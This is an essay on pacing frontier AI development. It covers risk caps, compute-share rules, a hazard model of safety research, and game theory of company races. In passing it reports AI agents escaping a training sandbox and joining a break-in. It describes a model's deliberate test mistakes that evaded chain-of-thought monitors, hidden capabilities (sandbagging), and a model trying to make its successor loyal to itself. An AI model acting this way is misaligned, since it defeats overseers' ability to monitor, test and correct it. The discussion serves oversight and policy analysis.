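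The last option is to cap risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to existential catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, a company must stay below 1% per month. The figure comes from a scenario in which regulation reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three companies at 1% each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a given month is about 97%, and the cumulative risk reaches 40% after roughly 17 months (1 − 0.97^17 ≈ 0.40).

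The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If the same three companies each stayed at 1% a month for three years, the chance of catastrophe would be about two-thirds, so the government would have to lower the cap if development took longer than expected.

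### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which it defines as the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all favour trying a moderate version now, so that governments and companies learn how to do it.

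In June, Anthropic set a more specific condition. It wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). By September, Amodei already wanted to slow down, though he still says no model can build its successor alone. He therefore wants to act earlier than Anthropic had proposed, which makes sense if a slowdown takes months to organise. Pachocki's condition concerns safety methods more than capabilities, since he wants voluntary slowdowns to continue until developers have to meet shared safety standards.

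OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published the same day as Amodei's second essay, sets out the rising limits on superintelligence that Altman wants. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman would let society decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI.

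OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which comes directly from the pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compare if everyone uses the same text. But like pretraining loss, it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stop at the agreed perplexity and then train the model to be a much better hacker or researcher.

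In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a developer that took the second principle seriously would have to hold back a model it couldn't monitor. But without a stated limit or an inspector, each developer would decide for itself whether it had complied.

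### What inspectors would have to see

Some proposals would require much more judgment from inspectors than others. The table leaves out embedded evaluators, who would be the inspectors for most of the proposals.

| What the rule restricts | Who would enforce it | What they would have to observe | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on improving frontier models | US government | Whether any chips do something other than serve customers | Stockpile training data for later |
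| Shares of computing power | Auditors, helped by whistleblowers | What each group of chips is doing, and whether the safety work is published | Have a customer generate training data and send it back, or train on customers' records |
| Use of new models for AI research (60–90 days or nine months) | Auditors or a government agency | What staff and agents use each model for | Describe capability research as safety work |
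| Capability without matching safeguards | A qualified agency | Tests of internal models, and evidence that the safeguards work | Train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Capability relative to people | Nobody named | Perplexity, and evidence for the safeguards | Improve the model through reinforcement learning |
| Estimated risk per month | Government, using outside assessors | Almost everything the company does and plans to do | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

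A full pause is the easiest to check, because almost any frontier training would break it. Agreed shares of computing power are harder to check, but doing so still mostly involves counting. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce them, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies. Companies would close the main loopholes by agreeing not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data.

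Rules that depend on capability are more vulnerable to models that hide what they can do. The group thinks auditors could probably detect hidden capabilities in two ways. They could give a model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out an ability it was concealing, and they could use AI to search the company's records for signs that the company had trained the model to fail. Neither method relies on the model's written reasoning, which is an advantage because a monitor that read only the reasoning missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes.

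A risk cap depends almost entirely on judgement, and people, including the heads of the AI companies, disagree enormously about these probabilities. Two careful assessors could easily put the same company at 0.2% and 5% a month. A weighted average would hide that disagreement, and the choice of weights could determine whether the company was allowed to continue. The group also worries that a hostile government could use vague risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule on computing shares would apply equally to every frontier company, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be easier to catch.

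But the rules that are easiest to check are also the crudest. If a developer caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a limit on computing power would slow the next training run but wouldn't require the company to stop using that model. A risk cap would give the company a strong reason to withdraw the model and switch to slower designs that people can monitor. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk cap ideal for this reason. Its plan to begin with simpler rules seems right, since nobody yet has a tested way to produce the risk estimates a cap would need.

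### Slowdowns so far

OpenAI has halted some frontier work at least twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the first halt came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman say this came at "a real competitive cost".

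How much a company loses by pausing depends partly on what else it can do with its chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI was so short of computing power for Astra that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position can sell at least some of the computing power it frees by not training. This supports the AI Futures Project's idea of slowing research by shifting chips to serving customers, though the company would still lose ground to any rival that kept training.

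Anthropic says its own slowdown did not follow an incident. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) lists the company's measures besides the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now moving, including several of its most senior capability leads. It has also restricted access to the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

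The delay to pretraining and the staff transfers should slow capability research most directly. The delay is only six weeks, but Amodei says that is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up with development. The pause lasts until Anthropic has better automatic filters against misuse. It protects the public from misuse of those models but does little to slow research, since staff can still use an unreleased model once the 14 days are over. Anthropic could even move chips from serving customers to research. The pause also widens the gap between what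 the company has and what the public has seen, whereas the nine-month lag would narrow it.

None of these measures is legally binding. Amodei describes them as experiments that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, and the company could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead. Its agreement to accept embedded evaluators is also voluntary, but it is firmer because METR can tell the public what it finds.

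### How governments have responded

TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action in August, after news of the rogue agents. Amodei published his plan in September, and Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported it within hours. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it, and Parekh writes that Washington then called it a hoax.

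The White House has since moved somewhat closer to the companies' position. The heads of AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Parekh lists the accord among the steps the industry is taking on its own, so it doesn't seem to add a legal duty. The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which can help contain an accident but doesn't slow AI development.

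Amodei supports three bills in Congress, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He presents them as ways to restrain China while American companies take more care. They would support his plan but would not put any of his five principles into law. Senate Democrats, whose party won both chambers in November's elections and takes control in January, are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress. Some senators also want a special committee on AI.

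Any bill will need the signature of President Trump, who ordered his administration in late 2025 to curtail state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI anyway, and Amodei intends his principles for states and other countries as well as for Congress. But no state can stop a training run under the duties described earlier. The European Commission might persuade a company to delay a release through its power over market access, though the company could keep using the model to build the next one.

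## A worked model of how much time safety research needs

Amodei hopes that slowing down will add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works out how productive safety research would have to be for a given delay to be long enough.

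Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. The regulator can easily keep both promises if safety research is very productive, but if the research is weak, staying under the ceiling could take years. The regulator has to choose its rules before it knows how productive the research will be.

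### State hazard and step hazard

The model covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and the hazard is its current chance per month, given that it hasn't happened yet.

State hazard, h, is Gan's term for the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. It builds up with time, because an agent with access to a company's servers, for example, has a new chance to abuse that access every day it runs. Step hazard, k, is the danger of each advance, when a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with the amount of capability gained, however long that takes. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like step hazard, since most of the agents ran on a new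 research model that OpenAI was still testing.

Safety knowledge, S, is the stock of methods for aligning models, looking inside them and testing them. It reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Pace is the capability gained per month. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard. In a made-up example, a model has a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.3, and its developer gains 0.1 of capability a month. With no safety knowledge, the hazard is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05 a month. Enough research to add 0.69 to S halves this to 0.025. If the developer then stops advancing but keeps the model running, only the halved state hazard of 0.01 a month remains.

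Adding up the hazard over every month gives the cumulative hazard, H, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A steady hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Slowing down affects state and step hazard differently. If a developer takes twice as long to make the same advance and learns nothing about safety in the meantime, it faces twice the state hazard and the same step hazard. Slowing down reduces the total hazard only if S grows enough during the extra months to offset the added state hazard.

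### Where the numbers come from

Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgements. The example figures again come from the AI Futures Project. In them, full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and capping each company's risk would cut that chance to about 40%. The permitted delay of 12 months is the group's estimate of how long China would take to catch up if the United States halted.

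Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, and keeps the illustrative split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example with 64% for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. These figures are closer to what Anthropic's accounts suggest.

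The most important input is the productivity of safety research. To estimate it, Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5%. This requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, about 36% of the later hazard is left, so H falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds about 0.02, and the total of 0.51 gives a probability of 40%. The 8.3% is therefore one group's guess about the effect of a policy, converted into a monthly rate.

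At that rate, safety research halves the hazard about every eight months. Putting all computing power into safety would give it 20 times as many chips, but by Gan's formula, research would produce knowledge only 2.74 times as fast. The hazard would then halve every 2.9 months at best.

### The calculation

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe within one month would be about 94% likely. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for an industry of three companies, or about 1.6% each. Gan chose it so that a developer that slows just enough to stay under it uses up exactly the 12 months allowed. The rest is arithmetic:

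1. The hazard has to fall from 2.82 to 0.0492, which is about 57-fold.
2. That takes 5.84 halvings, since 2^5.84 ≈ 57.
3. At 2.94 months per halving, the shortest possible time is 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, so safety research must be at least 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumed.

If productivity could be lower than 0.57, the regulator can't guarantee that it will keep both promises under any rule. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work wouldn't help, because the knowledge has to exist by the end and nobody can produce it faster than productivity allows.

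The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes safety research can use every chip for the whole period, which would leave none for building the final model, and because it leaves out step hazard. A productivity of 0.57 is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

Doubling the ceiling on the hazard to 0.0984 a month saves less than three months. The hazard then has to fall about 29-fold, which takes one fewer halving. The shortest time drops to 14.2 months and the required productivity to 0.47. Productivity matters much more, as the same arithmetic shows for other values.

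| Productivity, compared with Gan's assumption | Shortest total time, ceiling of 0.0492 | Delay beyond 18 months | Shortest total time, ceiling of 0.0984 | Delay beyond 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | None | 14 months | None |
| 0.75 | 23 months | 5 months | 19 months | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 16 months | 28 months | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 51 months | 57 months | 39 months |

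The two extra years that Amodei mentions as a possibility would lower the required productivity to 0.41 times the assumed level. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do much less. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the waiting period would delay AI at the level of top experts by about 3.5 to 5 months. Even if all of that delay fell within Gan's 18 months, safety research would still have to be at least 0.75 to 0.8 times as productive as assumed.

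Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He and Amodei may partly disagree about what counts as "very small", but in Gan's model a stricter standard explains little of the difference. Lowering the ceiling on risk a thousandfold requires ten more halvings, which take only about 29 months at the assumed productivity. Someone who expects it to take many years has to believe that safety research is several times less productive than Gan assumes, or that it gets harder as it goes on.

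A weakness of Gan's model is that its main scenario assumes each month of research at a given effort removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, so the tenth halving is as easy as the first. In most fields, researchers solve the easier problems first. If alignment is like that, the times in the table are too short, especially for strict ceilings.

### Learn, then replay

The 0.57 figure only rules out plans. Gan also gives a plan, called "learn-then-replay", that works if productivity is at least 0.69.

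For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so the same capability research needs 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the final model arrives in month 30.

The plan needs productivity above 0.57 mainly because it has to deal with step hazard. In the scenario, step hazard at full pace is as large as state hazard, so the danger at the end is twice 2.82 and must be halved one more time to fall below the ceiling. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, it is an open question whether any plan would keep both promises.

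At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the original full-speed scenario. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance is 2%. The year of waiting adds little risk because the first model's hazard is only about 0.002 a month.

Learn-then-replay does well because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. If the hazard were at that ceiling, 0.0492 a month, for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. A cap on the cumulative hazard would limit the overall probability directly, and Gan notes that the same arithmetic about deadlines would apply.

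Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years. Over five years they lose 13%. The percentage is much lower because services become far more valuable as models and computing power improve. At full speed, the first five years are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two. Gan values these services without adjusting for the chance that people survive to use them, so the 13% leaves out any benefit from preventing a catastrophe.

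Customers can lose less value if the regulator can rule out productivity below Gan's assumption. In that case, the developer learns for 7.5 months, then uses about 21% of its computing power for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value, though still about half of two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

Neither version looks commercially realistic. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for a chip supply that doubles every six months, yet the plan relies on that growth so that the replay takes only a small share of computing power. A government could perhaps fund the chips, or require only part of the industry's computing power to stop serving customers, but Gan's percentages wouldn't apply to either arrangement.

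### Whether to pause early or late

Under learn-then-replay, the whole delay comes at the beginning. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down later, when smarter models can help with alignment. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 for a similar reason.

Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. The developer then resumes its old schedule. Pausing at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing immediately remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. By then, the developer has already run much of the risk that the research could have prevented, and pausing with a more capable model is itself riskier.

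Waiting to pause is clearly better only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learn on the first model is useless for the last, the best time to pause is month 9. The risk then falls by 48 points instead of 45. That is a small gain for a plan that depends on people stopping at the right moment. Pausing too late could be very harmful, because at full speed capability covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, which account for three quarters of the total hazard.

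### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero. A slower developer then takes the same dangerous steps as a faster one and spends longer with each dangerous model.

Gan works this out for two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, adjusting the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. With minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, capability research gets 7.7% and the period stretches from 18 to 30 months. The chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points, to about 80%. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, to about 92%. The older models hold research back most when the frontier has recently been moving fast, so the extra months come late, when the models are most dangerous. (Gan uses a lag of 21 months instead of the proposed nine, so that both rules cause the same maximum delay.)

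Moving computing power from customers to safety, without changing capability research, leaves the risk at 75%. If safety research might be worthless, this is the only one of the three options that can't raise the risk in the model.

However, minimum shares would do harm only if research were extremely unproductive. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, they still lower the risk by about 15 points. Gan finds that they raise the risk at a hundredth of the assumed productivity, but a figure that low seems too pessimistic, given that developers have already trained some bad behaviour out of their models.

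A ceiling on monthly risk can backfire much sooner. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, a developer that slows down to obey the ceiling takes 52 months longer than at full speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points because the fairly low monthly risk accumulates over so many months. At half the assumed productivity, the result depends on what Gan holds fixed. If the risk at full speed stays at 75%, the ceiling raises it by 6.6 points. If the models stay as dangerous as in the original scenario, weaker research raises the risk at full speed to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. In both cases, the developer misses the 12-month deadline by a wide margin.

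So a regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is can either fix the shares of computing power, which makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, or put a ceiling on monthly risk, which leaves both the dates and the total risk uncertain.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Chips keep accumulating while capability research is paused. A developer that resumes with its old share of a much larger stock will advance faster than it would have without the pause. People call this available but unused capacity a computing overhang.

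In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the developer restarts at twice its old speed. If the pause comes at the very beginning, it delays the final model by only about five months.

The AI Futures Project worries about a larger version of this. An international agreement that lasted for years could leave a lot of "dry tinder", meaning computing power that isn't going into capabilities. If the agreement then collapsed, capabilities could jump very quickly. The growing stock of computing power also makes cheating easier to get away with. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that the longer a pause has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumes development reaches the frozen frontier, and the less time other countries have to respond.

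Oddly, catching up quickly after a pause makes people safer in Gan's main model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, because the first AI model is weak, and moving quickly through the later, more dangerous AI models subtracts 0.20. Under the same assumption, a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe.

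This result depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed, which is hard to believe. A developer that trains its next model before it understands the last one is presumably taking a bigger risk. If the monthly hazard from advancing rose with the square of the pace, doubling the pace would quadruple that hazard but halve the time each advance takes, so each advance would be twice as dangerous. Gan acknowledges that such a relationship could reverse the result.

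Learn-then-replay avoids the jump by making the developer restart with a smaller share of its chips. Someone would have to enforce that limit for another 18 months, while the company already owned the hardware to go faster. This would be harder than enforcing the pause, so a regulator would need to plan for both.

### How much the inputs matter

Many people put the risk far below 75%. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Rerunning the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% does not change the required productivities of 0.57 and 0.69.

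That stability comes from Gan lowering the ceiling in step with the danger. At a 25% risk, the ceiling becomes 0.0102 a month instead of 0.0492, so the hazard still has to fall 57-fold. A regulator could reasonably keep the original ceiling. The hazard would then have to fall only about 12-fold, which would take at least 10.5 months, and the required productivity would be 0.35. So people who think the danger is lower have good reason to ask for less delay, unless they also want a stricter standard.

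If full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the required productivity falls only to 0.50, and learn-then-replay works at 0.59 or above. But customers would lose 43% of five-year value because they would get nothing for the first four years.

A more serious problem is that safety knowledge may not carry over to stronger models. Under learn-then-replay, researchers spend a year studying a fairly weak model and rely on what they learn to protect people from a much more capable one. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so it would fail even if Gan's assumption about productivity were exactly right. A talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, raises the possibility that alignment techniques could stop working just as progress speeds up.

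Assuming that safety techniques transfer perfectly to new models is too optimistic, because one use of chain-of-thought monitoring has already stopped working well after a single generation. Monitors that read only the chain of thought could catch GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes on a test but missed most of GPT-6 Astra's. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions still worked well in other tests.

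The regulator also has to know how large the hazard is to enforce a ceiling on it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The AI Futures Project published the article on its own blog less than four months after describing a well-run risk cap as ideal. Westover adds that waiting until a model looks dangerous is like braking only near the edge of a cliff. Gan's numbers support that comparison, because at full speed the hazard crosses the ceiling in month 13 and is about 24 times the ceiling by month 18. An assessor who was a few months late would miss most of the danger.

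Finally, Gan assumes that the developer follows the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains that it might not, because each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

### Measuring the productivity of safety research

All of these results are multiples of the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan concludes that the most useful evidence would show how much safety research reduces the hazard and how well its findings carry over to stronger models.

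One could start by counting how many times misbehaviour has halved on existing tests. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, serious misbehaviour flags in OpenAI's coding simulation fell from 73 to 34, or about 1.1 halvings. Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, or about 2.5 halvings. On the test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the rate fell from 55.4% to zero, so the number of halvings can't be calculated. These results differ too much to give a single rate. Developers would need to agree in advance on a set of tests hard enough that models still sometimes fail.

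Comparing two models also mixes the effect of safety research with everything else that changed between them. A cleaner experiment would start with one model and measure how often it fails. A team would then spend a recorded amount of staff time and computing power making it safer, and outsiders would retest it using new tests the team hadn't seen. Repeating this over several months would show whether the failure rate keeps halving at the same pace or becomes harder to halve. Researchers could then compare the result with Gan's assumption of one halving every eight months at the usual level of effort.

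Researchers could measure how well knowledge carries over by applying existing methods, unchanged, to a stronger model. If a method cuts failures by 80% on one model (2.3 halvings) and by 40% on its successor (0.7 halvings), slightly less than a third of the protection has carried over. The automated research at Anthropic provides a little evidence of this kind. Some of the agents' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but another showed no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4.

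Companies would also have to record how much effort went into safety. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. To separate state hazard from step hazard, companies could log serious incidents per hour of use and compare models that have run unchanged for months with those that are new or still in training.

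None of this measures the chance of catastrophe directly, since no catastrophe has happened. Halving the number of unauthorised file deletions may not halve the chance of a takeover, and if a model recognises tests, the number could halve in tests but not in real use. Incidents outside the laboratory would provide some check, but they are rare, and developers don't always notice them. Estimating the hazard from test results will probably remain a matter of judgement for a long time.

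Even rough measurements could be valuable if they ruled out very low productivity. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that can rule out productivity below 0.69 can promise both safety and speed by giving up 13% of five-year customer value. If it can rule out productivity below 1, the loss falls to 4.1%.

The regulator also doesn't have to decide everything at the start. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting. It shows mathematically that the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit that changes as new information arrives. For AI, this would mean starting with a cautious limit and raising it if safety research proves productive. The results would have to come from research on existing models, because evidence from the most dangerous models would arrive too late.

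## Competition between companies and countries

A speed limit on AI development works only if developers obey it, and competition gives each of them a reason not to. Even a company that wants the whole industry to slow down can do better by racing, whether or not its rivals slow down.

### A two-company example

In an example with invented numbers, two companies are trying to build the same very powerful AI system. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of getting there first. If only one races, it has an 80% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 30% if both do. Winning is worth 1 and losing to the other company is worth 0.

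If a company also counts a catastrophe as 0, its expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the chance of winning. When both companies go slowly, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The last column of the table is for a company that counts a catastrophe as −3.

| This company | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff, catastrophe = 0 | Payoff, catastrophe = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
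| Slows | Slows | 10% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Races | Slows | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Slows | Races | 20% | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| Races | Races | 30% | 0.35 | −0.55 |

When catastrophe counts as 0, each company does better by racing, whether its rival slows (0.64 against 0.45) or races (0.35 against 0.16). Both companies therefore race and get 0.35 each, although they would get 0.45 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When catastrophe counts as −3, each company does better by slowing whatever its rival does, so they don't need an agreement to slow down.

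Counting catastrophe as 0 means treating the end of the world as no worse than losing to a competitor. Few executives would say they believe that, but a company that considers only its own profits is in roughly that position. The companies switch from racing to slowing when the value given to catastrophe falls to −1.9. At −1.5, both still race, even though each expects to lose 0.10.

Fearing catastrophe is not enough to make a company slow down, because other beliefs matter too:

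- **How much speed adds to the danger.** If a company thinks all three risks are half as large, it races even when catastrophe counts as −3.
- **What the rival will do.** If one company racing is enough to raise the risk to 25%, a company that counts catastrophe as −3 slows if its rival slows and races if its rival races.
- **What the rival would do with victory.** If a company counts its rival's victory as −1 instead of 0, it races again, even with catastrophe at −3.

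The last belief is close to Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The right remedy depends on which belief makes the companies race. In the 25% case, inspectors who can show each company that the other has slowed would be enough. If catastrophe counts as 0, inspectors alone would achieve nothing, because each company would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed, so the companies would need a rule with penalties.

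### What the formal models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of a race to build AI. In it, several teams each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can rise when there are more teams, when they mind more about a rival winning, and when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. These results depend on the assumption that the first AI will be so powerful that finishing first is worth a great deal of risk.

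Teams in that model decide only once, so none can respond if a rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, and there is no danger while the best AI model stays below it. If the best AI model is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

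If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they pace themselves. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one they get depends on what each expects of the other. Pacing costs them growth. If profits would grow at a monthly rate *a* with both companies racing, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, companies that keep to the threshold grow at only *g* × *a*. They are both better off pacing when

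monthly chance of disaster while racing ≥ (1 − g) × a

For example, if racing would raise profits by 10% a month and safety advances at 60% of full speed, the monthly risk has to be at least about 4%. Even then, each company may race, because it earns more by pulling ahead of its rival than by advancing alongside it.

This model relies on companies being able to see what their rivals are doing. When new capabilities stay hidden until release, pacing is harder to sustain, because a company that speeds up can build a lead before anyone reacts. The finding that information is dangerous applies to teams that decide only once, which can use information about their rivals only to judge how much safety to sacrifice, whereas a company that can change speed later can also use it to reward restraint.

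*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same thing happens at −1.5 in the two-company example.

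The critical number also affects whether giving companies more resources is a good idea. Below it, companies spend some of the extra resources on safety and the risk can fall, although AI still arrives sooner. These results are weaker if safety work also improves products, as human feedback did, because companies then face less of a trade-off between spending on speed and spending on safety.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to measure what drives the race, using the same scenario as in the previous section. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a company to accept it. If one rule bound all three, the answer would be 0.0025, which is simply the cost of waiting a month for profits. For a company in a race, the answer is about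 0.083:

- 0.0025 for the cost of waiting
- 0.005 because the company ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two
- 0.075 because a month's delay helps its rivals win the prize

The companies therefore finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies themselves, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

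Gan assumes that companies race this fast rather than predicting it, and makes the prize just attractive enough to produce that speed. The large role of the prize therefore partly reflects that choice. The race would also slow to the pace of the common rule if every company instantly published everything it learned about capabilities, because no company could then get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some of what they learned.

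*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when everyone could die. But it also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter a company from releasing an unsafe system.

### Slowing down alone

Many people in the industry argue that a company that pauses alone only changes who leads. Its rivals carry on, the dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway, and a company that cared enough to pause has less influence over them. The usual reply is that a leading company can use part of its lead to work on safety. For example, a company that is four months ahead can delay for three months and still be in front.

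In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% when one of the three companies almost stops its capability research. The other two respond by cutting the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%, because they have slightly less to gain from speed. This reduction in risk is only 27% of what applying the same limit to all three companies would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, rivals should respond to a credible commitment to slower, safer work by slowing down too, which can leave every company better off. Anthropic's commitments are only partly credible in this sense, since the company could still abandon them.

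There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators within a day. But letting evaluators in reduces a company's lead much less than delaying a model would.

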